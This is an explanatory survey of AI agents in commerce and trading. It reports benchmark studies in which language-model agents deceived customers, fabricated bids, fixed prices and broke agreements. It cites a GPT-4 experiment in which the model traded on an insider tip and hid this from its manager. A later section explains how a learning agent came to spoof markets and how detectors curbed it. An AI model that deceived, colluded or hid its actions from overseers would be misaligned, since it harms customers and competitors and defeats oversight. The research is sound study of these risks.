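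Some newer models follow such norms in business too. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put language models in charge of two coffee roasters and gave both a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed on the first day that the firms sell each other coffee at an absurd price so that both could record the revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other roaster, it replied that the trade had no economic substance and added, "I do not want to take part in that, whatever the target." It did not accept the proposal in any of three runs.

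When Astra ran both roasters, each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 in revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash also accepted Astra's proposal in most runs, but Sonnet 5.5 refused. Sonnet 5.5 had the same target as the others, so its refusal probably came from its earlier training. Each pairing had only three runs, and the target was revenue, not profit.

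### A year of running vending machines

The largest body of evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents (usually four) sell to the same customers and can email each other. Each starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 and is scored on its own profit.

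Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, written with Andon Labs. They tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, some alone and some in groups of four. They told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, invented company policies to avoid returns and fixed prices with competitors. Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one caught another undercutting the agreed prices.

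The agents also paid for the text they processed, so thinking about a refund request added to their expenses. In the reasoning logs, they went from weighing requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. They could evidently consider a customer's claim on its merits, but stopped when doing so cost money.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate. His paper gives examples but does not measure how common it was. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured this in emails from the same Arena. They analysed 2,583 emails between agents running on 13 models, from 20 simulated years. They also checked the instructions they could still read and found no mention of deception or collusion.

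A language model classified each email, and a program checked the email's factual claims against the simulator's records. They flagged 12.6% of emails for containing a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. All 20 simulations had at least one flagged email, as did 59 of the 79 businesses. When two other models did the classifying, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

Much of this misconduct may not have been deliberate. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false factual claims, often about payments or deliveries the sender had supposedly made. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of these emails, and none contained an explicit plan to deceive. For the other kinds of misconduct, such as price-fixing, they found explicit intent in 33 of 87 cases. If all the false claims were innocent mistakes, the rate of misconduct would be 4.4%.

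However, the summaries can miss an agent's intentions. The summaries also showed knowing misrepresentation behind 69 emails that had looked innocent. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. It would help to know whether the false claims usually favoured the sender, since honest mistakes should not consistently favour one side.

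Agents had 1.65 times the odds of sending a competitor a flagged email if that competitor had recently sent them one. Running low on stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, although this effect was weaker when the other models did the classifying. More capable models were neither more nor less honest. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the main classification, had the highest.

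Every agent in these simulations had a profit goal, so the results cannot show how much of the misconduct the goal caused. Measuring that requires changing the instruction and keeping everything else the same.

### Changing the prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing products. In each round, the agents could see earlier prices and their own notes from previous rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level although no one had told the agents to collude, and small, harmless-looking changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose.

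*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested more targeted changes. The table shows some of the results, with extra profit measured on a scale like the one Dou and colleagues used for their speculators.

| Instruction | Average price | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit; your behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
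| Maximise profit; your thoughts will be monitored | 1.72 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| *Benchmark: full competition* | 1.47 | 0 |
| *Benchmark: perfect cartel* | 1.93 | 1 |

Telling the agents to avoid collusion cut their extra profit by more than half, but the average price rose almost to the cartel level. By Wertheimer's standard, which compares a price with the competitive one, customers got a worse deal than they did without the instruction. The instruction covered how agents should treat their competitors but not what they should charge. The margins of error are wide, so the differences between the prompts are uncertain.

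Fines from a second AI agent acting as a warden had little effect, and extra profit was still 0.39. Steering the model's reasoning directly, instead of changing its instructions, worked much better and lowered the price to 1.49.

High prices do not prove that language models are colluding, any more than they did for simple learners. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that an agent's written plans are also weak evidence, because they may not drive its choices. One of the paper's tests changes the currency, for example by multiplying all prices and costs by 100. Agents in a genuine cartel should still earn the same proportion of the cartel's extra profit. If that proportion changes, the agents are probably following a fixed rule, such as always adding 50 to the cost.

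Agents' intentions are easier to see when they can talk. In a simulated auction in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a seller run by DeepSeek R1 wrote to the others, "Set min ask 66 to maintain profit. Cost 65. Avoid undercutting." Analysts rated its conduct in that game 10 out of 10 for illegality, so this is an extreme example and provides little evidence of how often agents do this.

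Agents can also divide a market without talking. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. Given a memory of past rounds, the firms came to specialise in different goods, so each faced less competition. A survey, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), cites evidence that strict enforcement by an outside institution was needed to curb this kind of collusion. As with simple learners, many of these experiments involve only two agents. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jussi Keppo and three co-authors which found that collusion weakens when agents differ in the ways one would expect in practice.

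### Better and worse versions

Andon Labs has run the vending test on successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all deceived others to make money. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, and showed no signs of the earlier models' deception. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described the next model, Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier ones.

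Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors. Its honesty may have reduced its profits, or it may have been a weaker model for this kind of work. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a spatial reasoning test where lying gives no advantage, which supports the second explanation.

Opus 5 followed in July. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids in the vending test. It also broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3 (Vending Times, 2026). A good record on a developer's own tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when competing for profit.

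Breaking agreements was not clearly profitable. Several outlets credited Opus 5 with a record balance of $11,182 in the competitive test, but TechFeed attributes that figure to five runs in which the model worked alone. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the competitive round with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. One round is too little evidence to tell which approach earns more.

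### Training a model to win sales

Nobody retrained the vending agents during the simulation, so they learned nothing permanent from their profits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when training rewards commercial success. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Another language model played twenty customers, who chose between the pitches.

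One training method made each model more likely to write pitches like the winners. Another also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The instructions told the models to stay truthful throughout. El and Zou then tested them on 1,024 new products:

| Model | Training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
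| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The abstract presents its main result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. On 1,024 products, that is about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rate rose more, but its sales barely improved, so there is little sign that the misleading claims won customers.

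El and Zou also trained the models to write popular social media posts, where the effect on Qwen was much clearer. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training for success can make a model less honest, but it did not do so reliably in these experiments.

The commercial gains seem to carry over to real people. When participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

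Optimising for profit can also change an agent's behaviour without retraining the model. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) revised the agents' instructions over several rounds to increase profit. The agents' prices became more stable and their profits more equal, closer to what a cartel would earn, although total profit did not change significantly. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most searches the same way as Beale and colleagues' AI, but over prompts instead of strategies.

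### Permission, game or training

An agent might set fairness aside because it reads the profit instruction as permission. Every prompt in *When Agents Collude* (2026) puts the model in charge of a company's share portfolio. The neutral version tells it to act in the company's interest. The profit-maximising version tells it that returns are its only purpose and that it will be judged only on profit. A third version encourages it to cheat, lie and break the law. The profit-maximising version mentions no misconduct, but an employee who received it might well conclude that the boss did not care how the profit was made.

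The role dates from a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. The vending tests show that much newer models also deceive others for profit, sometimes without any instruction about conduct.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models' behaviour depends on what the owner asks for. Language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions that named the specific misconduct reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that the research covered 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. It also reports that people cheated more when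 they could give the machine a broad goal, as an owner does with "maximise profit", instead of telling it to cheat.

Permission cannot fully explain the difference, though, because Sonnet 5.5 and Astra had the same revenue target and only Astra faked sales to meet it.

The agents may instead treat the simulation as a game. Bluffing is fair in poker, and a model that believes the customers are imaginary has less reason to refund them. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Vending Times that it is unclear whether the models know they are in an experiment. If they do, these studies may exaggerate how badly the same agents would behave with real money. The drop in extra profit under monitoring does not rule this out, because an agent playing a game could treat monitoring as one more rule. A proper test would change only whether the agent believed that the money and customers were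 real.

The evidence that training matters is stronger. Andon Labs ran successive Claude models through the same kind of business, and their conduct improved and then got worse again. Li and colleagues found that misconduct rates varied more than four times as much between models from the same developer as between developers. These differences must come from the models themselves, and training is the main thing that changes from one version to the next. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and then rationalise what they do.

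But training can change a model's conduct in several ways. A model might behave better because it interprets its instructions more strictly, or because it has become better at recognising a test. Only El and Zou isolated training for commercial success, and its effect on honesty in sales was small. Training on profit is therefore a plausible cause of the misconduct in the vending tests, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. A firm that tested Opus 4.8 in May and replaced it with Fable 5 in June could not have relied on the May result.

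## Fairness as part of the objective function

Most of the agents described so far had no fairness term in their objective. A designer can add one, but must first define fairness as a formula, and each available formula expresses a different idea of what is fair.

A small example shows how they differ. A trading agent can supply 12 units of liquidity, meaning that it can fill orders for 12 units of some asset, and two clients each want all of them. Client A gains £3 from each unit and client B gains £1. If A gets x units and B gets the rest, their gains are

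u_A = 3x and u_B = 12 − x

The efficient division gives A everything because this makes the total gain largest. A gains £36 and B gains £0.

### Adding the clients' gains to the profit

The simplest approach is to add the clients' gains to the firm's profit, with a weight w for how much they count:

objective = own profit + w × (u_A + u_B)

Suppose the firm earns a fee of £1 on each unit that goes to A and £2 on each unit that goes to B, and the clients' gains are counted after fees. Each unit for A then adds 1 + 3w to the objective, and each unit for B adds 2 + w. If w is zero, the agent gives everything to B, but once w rises above 0.5, it gives everything to A.

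The extra term makes the agent more efficient but not more even-handed. Even if the designer weighted B's gains more heavily than A's, the agent would still give all 12 units to whichever client scored higher.

### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. With two people, it is

utility = own gain − envy × max(0, other's gain − own gain) − guilt × max(0, own gain − other's gain)

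The envy term applies to someone who is behind and the guilt term to someone who is ahead. The formula compares the decision-maker's gain with someone else's, so suppose that the agent now works for A and controls all 12 units. Each unit it gives up costs A £3 and brings B £1, so the gap between them shrinks by £4. Giving units away raises the agent's utility if 4 × guilt is more than 3, so the guilt weight must be above 0.75. The agent then gives units away until both clients gain £9, whereas with a lower weight it keeps all 12.

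The guilt weight needed to produce an equal split depends on how much the better-off trader must give up to narrow the gap. When two traders bargain over a price, every £1 that the better-off trader gives up goes to the other and narrows the gap by £2, so a weight above 0.5 is enough.

### Nash welfare and maximin

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the gains, u_A × u_B. Maximising it gives each client 6 units, for gains of £18 and £6. Under this measure, a transfer is justified if it raises one client's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. If A had 9 units and B had 3, moving one unit to B would lower A's gain by 11% and raise B's by 33%. At 6 units each, the same move would lower A's gain and raise B's by 17%, so there is no longer a reason to make it.

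Measuring someone's gains on a different scale does not change this division. If the agent counted A's gains in pence, the product would be 100 times larger for every division, and 6 units each would still be best. This is useful when nobody knows how to compare £1 for A with £1 for B.

Maximin maximises the smallest gain. It gives 3 units to A and 9 to B, so that both gain £9. It is associated with John Rawls, whose thought experiment Angel and McCabe used to defend fast trading. Maximin can produce unequal gains. If B could use only 5 units, the usual version would give B those 5 and A the other 7, since leaving them unused would help nobody.

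### From efficiency to equality

A single family of formulas connects these rules. An α-fair agent maximises

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α is 1

where α sets the aversion to inequality and has nothing to do with the learning rate in Q-learning. As *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains, the family runs from the plain total at α = 0 to maximin as α goes to infinity. At α = 1 it gives the same answer as Nash welfare, because maximising a sum of logarithms also maximises the product.

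Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measured what such rules cost in efficiency:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ largest possible total

In the liquidity example, the best α-fair division makes A's gain 3^(1/α) times as large as B's:

| α | Units for A and B | Gains of A and B | Total gain | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
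| 0 (total gain) | 12 and 0 | £36 and £0 | £36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 and 3 | £27 and £3 | £30 | One sixth |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 6 and 6 | £18 and £6 | £24 | One third |
| 2 | 4.4 and 7.6 | £13.20 and £7.60 | £20.80 | 42% |
| Infinity (maximin) | 3 and 9 | £9 and £9 | £18 | One half |

The price of fairness is high because the clients benefit unequally from the same units. If B also gained £3 per unit, an equal split would not reduce the total gain.

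Bertsimas and colleagues also worked out the worst case for n people who would each gain the same amount if the rule favoured them alone. They assumed that the decision-maker can mix any two possible outcomes, for example by choosing between them at random. The price of fairness is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for Nash welfare and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin:

| People | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
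| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 16 | 56% | 78% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The loss in the liquidity example exceeds the 9% and 11% limits because A could gain up to £36 and B only £12. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) extends the limits to people whose maximum gains differ. By its formula, when one of two clients could gain three times as much as the other, maximising Nash welfare lowers their total gain by at most one third, which is the loss in this example. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) improves several of these limits.

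Worst cases are a poor guide to what a firm with 100 ordinary clients would lose by being fair. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) addresses that question by studying maximin when people's gains are random. A firm could also calculate this loss from its own records if it knew what its clients gained.

### A guaranteed minimum

A designer can set a minimum gain instead of weighing fairness against profit or total gain. Suppose the agent maximises the total gain while ensuring that B gains at least £4. It gives 8 units to A and 4 to B, for gains of £24 and £4, and the price of fairness is 22%. A minimum suits standards of fairness that require everyone to have enough but allow inequality above that level.

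The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the condition into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

u_A + u_B + λ(u_B − 4)

The right λ is the amount by which the total falls when B's guarantee rises by £1. Raising the guarantee by £1 takes one unit from A. A loses £3 and B gains £1, so the total falls by £2 and λ is 2. If λ isn't known in advance, a training program can find it by raising λ whenever B gets less than the guarantee and lowering it whenever B gets more.

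A fixed weight λ would not have the same effect as a minimum here, because the agent would give B nothing if λ were just below 2 and everything if it were just above 2. A minimum is also easier to explain to a client, but the designer still has to justify setting it at £4 rather than £6.

### A market maker trained for equal treatment

In *Profit equitably*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2021), all at JPMorgan, added a fairness term to the reward of a simulated market maker. Their market also contained "value" traders, who had information about the share's worth; momentum traders, who followed price trends; and consumers, who represented private investors. Each consumer placed one market order a day, at a random time, to buy or sell a random amount.

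The researchers wanted consumers to get similar results whenever they happened to trade. They measured a consumer's return by comparing the price of the trade with the market price a fixed time later. Someone who bought at £10.02 and saw the price fall to £9.97 had a return of −5p. They then sorted the returns into 12 ranges and calculated

equitability = 1 − H ÷ log 12, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of consumers in range k, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the returns are. If every consumer falls into the same range, H is zero and equitability is 1. If half fall into one range and half into another, equitability is 0.72. It reaches 0 when the consumers are spread evenly over all 12 ranges.

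This measures only how alike consumers' returns are, so a market in which everyone lost the same amount would score a perfect 1. The score also ignores how far apart the ranges are, so a market where half the consumers lose a little and half lose a lot could score the same as one where two groups have nearly equal returns.

Before training anything, Dwarakanath and colleagues tested market makers that followed simple rules for how wide a spread to quote and at how many prices to place orders. The settings that treated consumers more equally made less profit. They then trained a market maker by Q-learning with the reward

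reward = trading profit + η × change in equitability

where η sets how much profit a given improvement in equitability is worth. The agent chose from six combinations of spread and depth every five seconds, and it trained for 1,000 simulated days. Including the change in equitability, instead of one score at the end of the day, told the agent sooner which quotes had helped.

As η rose, the agent learned to quote narrower spreads and place orders at more prices, and consumers' returns varied less. It also made more profit than the rule-based market makers at similar levels of equitability. Some of the extra profit probably came from learning itself, since the trained agent could adjust to its holdings and the balance of buy and sell orders, while the rule-based ones could at most follow the current spread. Comparing the agent with the same learner at η = 0 is a better way to measure the profit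 lost to fairness. Still, the experiment shows that a firm can train an agent for this kind of fairness without giving up much profit, at least relative to a simple strategy.

Its effect on efficiency is less clear. Narrower spreads usually allow more worthwhile trades, but these consumers traded once a day whatever the price, so the simulation could not show this gain. Equitability was also higher when the market maker supplied more of the liquidity and the value traders supplied less. Value traders bring information into the price, so a market could become fairer by this measure by becoming less informationally efficient.

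### An exchange that learns its fees

Dwarakanath and colleagues concluded that market makers lose money by treating consumers more equally, and suggested that exchanges or regulators might pay them to do it. *Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2022) tested this in a similar simulation in which the exchange also learned. The exchange set a fee for traders who took liquidity, such as consumers, and a payment for those who provided it, and either could be negative. Its reward was its own profit plus η times a measure of how equal the traders' profits were.

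This time they measured inequality with a generalised entropy index, which for n traders with profits yᵢ and average profit μ is

inequality = (1 ÷ 2n) × Σ [(yᵢ/μ)² − 1]

In the liquidity example, the index is 0.5 for gains of £36 and £0, 0.125 for £18 and £6, and 0 for £9 each. The index has the advantage of separating inequality within a group from inequality between groups, so the designer could choose how much weight to give to consumers and how much to the market maker.

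As η increased, the exchange earned less and consumers earned more. In some settings, the exchange switched from paying consumers and charging the market maker to charging consumers and paying the market maker. Consumers still earned more despite the fees because the market maker then had more reason to offer them good prices. The fees tended to favour whichever group had the larger weight, but when η was high, moving weight from consumers to the market maker also raised consumers' profits. The best way for a designer to help one group may therefore be to reward another, but the designer has to run the market to find out whether it is.

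The index can exaggerate inequality when the average profit is close to zero, which can happen in trading because one side's profit is often the other's loss. For profits of £110 and £92, the index is 0.004. If both profits fall by £100, to £10 and −£8, the gap is still £18, but the index rises to 40.5 because the average is now only £1. An agent trained on this index could learn more from the average than from the inequality.

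### Language models trained on moral choices

A language model can learn from examples of the choices that a formula implies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o in this way. One version imitated *homo economicus*, who maximises their own expected payoff. The other imitated *homo moralis*, a model by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull of someone who also asks what would happen if everyone acted as they do:

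utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected opponent + κ × own payoff against an opponent with the same strategy

With κ at zero, this is *homo economicus*. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for the moral version.

Every training example was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they betray each other. Someone who betrays a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. The formulas require a belief about the opponent, so the researchers used the average beliefs of people in an earlier experiment. Those people expected first movers to cooperate 33% of the time, and second movers to cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after betrayal.

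Consider two strategies that both open by cooperating and answer betrayal with betrayal. They differ only in how they answer cooperation. The payoffs are averages over moving first and second:

| Reply to cooperation | Against the expected opponent | Against the same strategy | *Homo moralis* utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Betray | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |

*Homo economicus* therefore betrays a partner who cooperates, while *homo moralis* does not. Each version of GPT-4o was trained on 400 worked answers of this kind, with different payoffs.

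The training had a large effect. In new prisoner's dilemmas, the moral version returned cooperation 89% of the time and the self-interested version never did, compared with 98% for the original GPT-4o and 31% for people. Lu and colleagues also estimated κ from the models' choices, and found values of 0.05 for the original, 0.41 for the moral version (target 0.5) and 0.17 for the self-interested version (target 0). Describing the two characters in the prompt, without retraining, did not produce consistent behaviour.

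The models followed the formulas less closely outside the game they were trained on. In the ultimatum game, accepting an unequal offer always paid more than rejecting it, so neither formula gave a reason to reject one. Yet the moral version rejected 51% of these offers and the self-interested version rejected 44%.

Lu and colleagues also had the models rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The moral version's rating was 66 with a family member in the car and 67 with a coworker. The self-interested version's ratings were 20 and 88. But the original GPT-4o's ratings were already 66 and 71, so the moral training added little impartiality on this question.

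The test closest to trading was a pricing game between two sellers, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a cartel price of 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival brings in more sales. The table shows average prices when both sellers used the same model:

| Model | Long-run profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
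| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral sellers charged the least under both prompts and went below the competitive price. These averages come from only three runs of 300 rounds for each model and prompt. When a moral seller faced a self-interested one, the moral seller charged slightly more.

The moral version's formula should lead to higher prices than its agents charged, although Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with it. Asking "what if we both charged this price?" leads a seller towards the cartel price, which is best for the two sellers together. With κ at 0.5, two such sellers in a single round would settle at about 1.71, roughly halfway between the competitive and cartel prices. The low prices were good for customers, but they probably came from some other effect of the training. The formula doesn't include customers,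 so an agent that followed it faithfully would be considerate towards its competitor at customers' expense.

### Whose gains count, and how much

All these experiments moved agents towards a fairness measure, at a seemingly small cost in the market maker's case, but someone had to choose the measure first. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that no principle is universally accepted as the fairest, and an agent trained to maximise α-fairness cannot work out what α should be.

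Someone must also decide whose gains the formula counts. Suppose the firm has a third client, C, who would gain £2 per unit but whom it usually turns away. If the formula leaves C out, maximin gives A and B £9 each. If it includes C, all three get about £6.55. Both divisions are perfectly fair according to the formula.

The result depends just as much on how gains are compared between clients. If B is a struggling pensioner and A a wealthy fund, £1 might do three times as much good for B. Each unit would then produce the same benefit whoever received it, so maximin would give each client 6 units and the price of fairness would fall from one half to zero. Even without judging how much good £1 does each client, gains can be compared in more than one way. Bertsimas and colleagues apply maximin to each person's gain divided by the most that person could get. In the example this also gives each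 client 6 units, for gains of £18 and £6, whereas comparing pounds directly gives each client £9.

Their analysis also assumes that the decision-maker knows what everyone gains, whereas a trading agent often has to rely on what clients tell it. Under maximin in pounds, if A claimed to gain only £1 per unit, it would receive 6 units instead of 3 and double its real gain to £18. The same lie would not help A under Nash welfare, which in this example gives each client 6 units whatever gains per unit they report.

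## Teaching an agent the rules of the market

A designer who can't settle which fairness formula to use could train the agent to obey market regulations instead. Legislators have already written these rules and given regulators the power to punish violations, so the designer doesn't have to choose α or decide whose gains count. But the rules cover only part of fairness, mainly deception and other procedural wrongs. They generally leave traders free to take most of the gain from a trade. Azzutti (2024) also warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* that European law may not cover some forms of learned tacit collusion.

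### What the law forbids

In 2010, the US Congress banned spoofing on exchanges for futures and other derivatives. The law defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". High-frequency trading had created opportunities for spoofing, according to the appeal judgment in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Justia, 2017).

The same law also bans "violating" bids or offers, for example by paying £10.03 when someone else is offering the same contract at £10.02, and disrupting trade in the closing period, when the exchange works out its settlement prices. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the law, explained all three bans in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013).

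The main European law is the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014). It prohibits trades, orders and other behaviour that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. It also prohibits behaviour that is likely to have these effects. Azzutti notes that the EU's highest court has ruled that it doesn't matter how briefly an artificial price lasts. This matters for algorithms, since Coscia's spoofing took less than a second. A separate directive requires member states to treat serious, intentional manipulation as a crime.

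These provisions differ in what the trader must have had in mind:

| Provision | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| US ban on violating bids or offers | None, under the CFTC's 2011 proposal |
| US ban on disrupting the closing period | At least recklessness |
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order |
| EU regulation | None stated |
| EU criminal law | Intent |

### Rules that depend on intent

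A Q-learning agent may post a bid without anything like an intent to cancel it. It bids because bidding has the highest value in its table for the current state. In the next state, cancelling has the highest value, so it cancels. Nobody at the firm needs to have planned this sequence either.

Carelessness by the firm would not count as the intent that spoofing requires. The CFTC's 2011 proposal excluded reckless trading from the definition of spoofing, and in its first spoofing case the agency required intent "beyond recklessness", as Mondaq's *CFTC Update Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case* reports. An agent that learned to spoof on its own might therefore break no American spoofing rule. More generally, Azzutti and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that rules based on intent and causation may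 stop working when trading agents are autonomous and opaque.

The European regulation avoids some of this difficulty because it focuses on effects. But Azzutti points out that investigators usually need to consider a trader's motives, since honest and manipulative orders can look alike. An annex to the regulation lists indicators of manipulation but states that they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves.

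An agent's lack of intent is less of a problem for its designer than for a prosecutor, because the designer can train the agent to avoid a pattern of orders regardless of intent, provided someone can recognise the pattern.

### Building a spoofing detector

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tried this in a simulated stock market with 1,010 background traders. Five hundred traded at random around a private valuation, and another 500 bought below their valuation and sold above it. The remaining ten predicted short-term price movements from the order book, as some high-frequency firms do. A spoofer could mislead these ten directly, because they treated waiting orders as a sign of demand.

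Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed bids slightly below the best bid and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. When the order-book traders had pushed the price up, it sold its shares and cancelled the bids. The program made money under a wide range of settings.

He then recorded every order and cancellation in the market and divided each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions, about 2.6 million in all. Around 3% came from the spoofing program, and he labelled those as spoofing. He trained a neural network to score each sequence from 0 (normal) to 1 (spoofing). On sequences not used in training, the network missed one of about 17,000 spoofing examples and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

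Real spoofing would be much harder to detect. Byrd's detector used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell. It did not need prices or sizes because the spoofing program's actions followed a distinctive pattern. A real market also contains market makers, which place and cancel orders all day for legitimate reasons. Byrd knew which program he had written to spoof, so he never had to infer intent from orders.

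### An agent that learns to spoof

Next, Byrd replaced the spoofing program with a Q-learning agent. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. The agent could choose from actions that are not suspicious by themselves: buying immediately, bidding slightly below the market, selling its shares, cancelling its orders, replacing its bids or doing nothing.

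A restricted version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It had no orders to cancel, so it could not spoof, but it still learned to trade profitably, earning an average of $405 a day and losing money on only 5% of days. The unrestricted agent, rewarded only for profit, learned to spoof. It earned $61,764 a day, and its orders got an average detector score of 0.755.

The table shows average daily results in dollars. Byrd trained each learner for ten simulated days, tested it for another ten and repeated this ten times. The order-book column leaves out the trader with the fastest connection, which usually did better than the other nine.

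| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Each order-book trader | Each value trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | 263 | 1,268 |
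| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 |

The unrestricted learner's profit depended heavily on the size of its bids. The $61,764 is for bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares, the agent earned $120,997 a day. The score of 0.755, however, is an average over all the bid sizes Byrd tried.

### Two ways of using the detector

The last two rows show agents that Byrd trained with guidance from the detector. One method was reward shaping, which means changing the reward signal during training so that the agent learns different behaviour. When the agent sold its shares at a profit r, it received

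r′ = r × (1 − detector score)

A $1,000 profit was worth the full $1,000 if the detector gave the agent's recent orders a score of 0, but only $100 if the score was 0.9.

The other method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Byrd's agent picked actions at random, with better actions more likely. An action with table entry Q had a weight of e^Q, and its probability was its share of the total weight. For reranking, the program added each possible action to the agent's recent history, ran the detector on the result and changed the weight to

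e^(Q × (1 − detector score))

Suppose the agent can either cancel its bids, which has an entry of 2, or wait, which has an entry of 1. The weights are 7.4 and 2.7, so it cancels 73% of the time. If the detector gives cancelling a score of 0.9 and waiting 0, the weight for cancelling falls to 1.2 and the agent cancels only 31% of the time.

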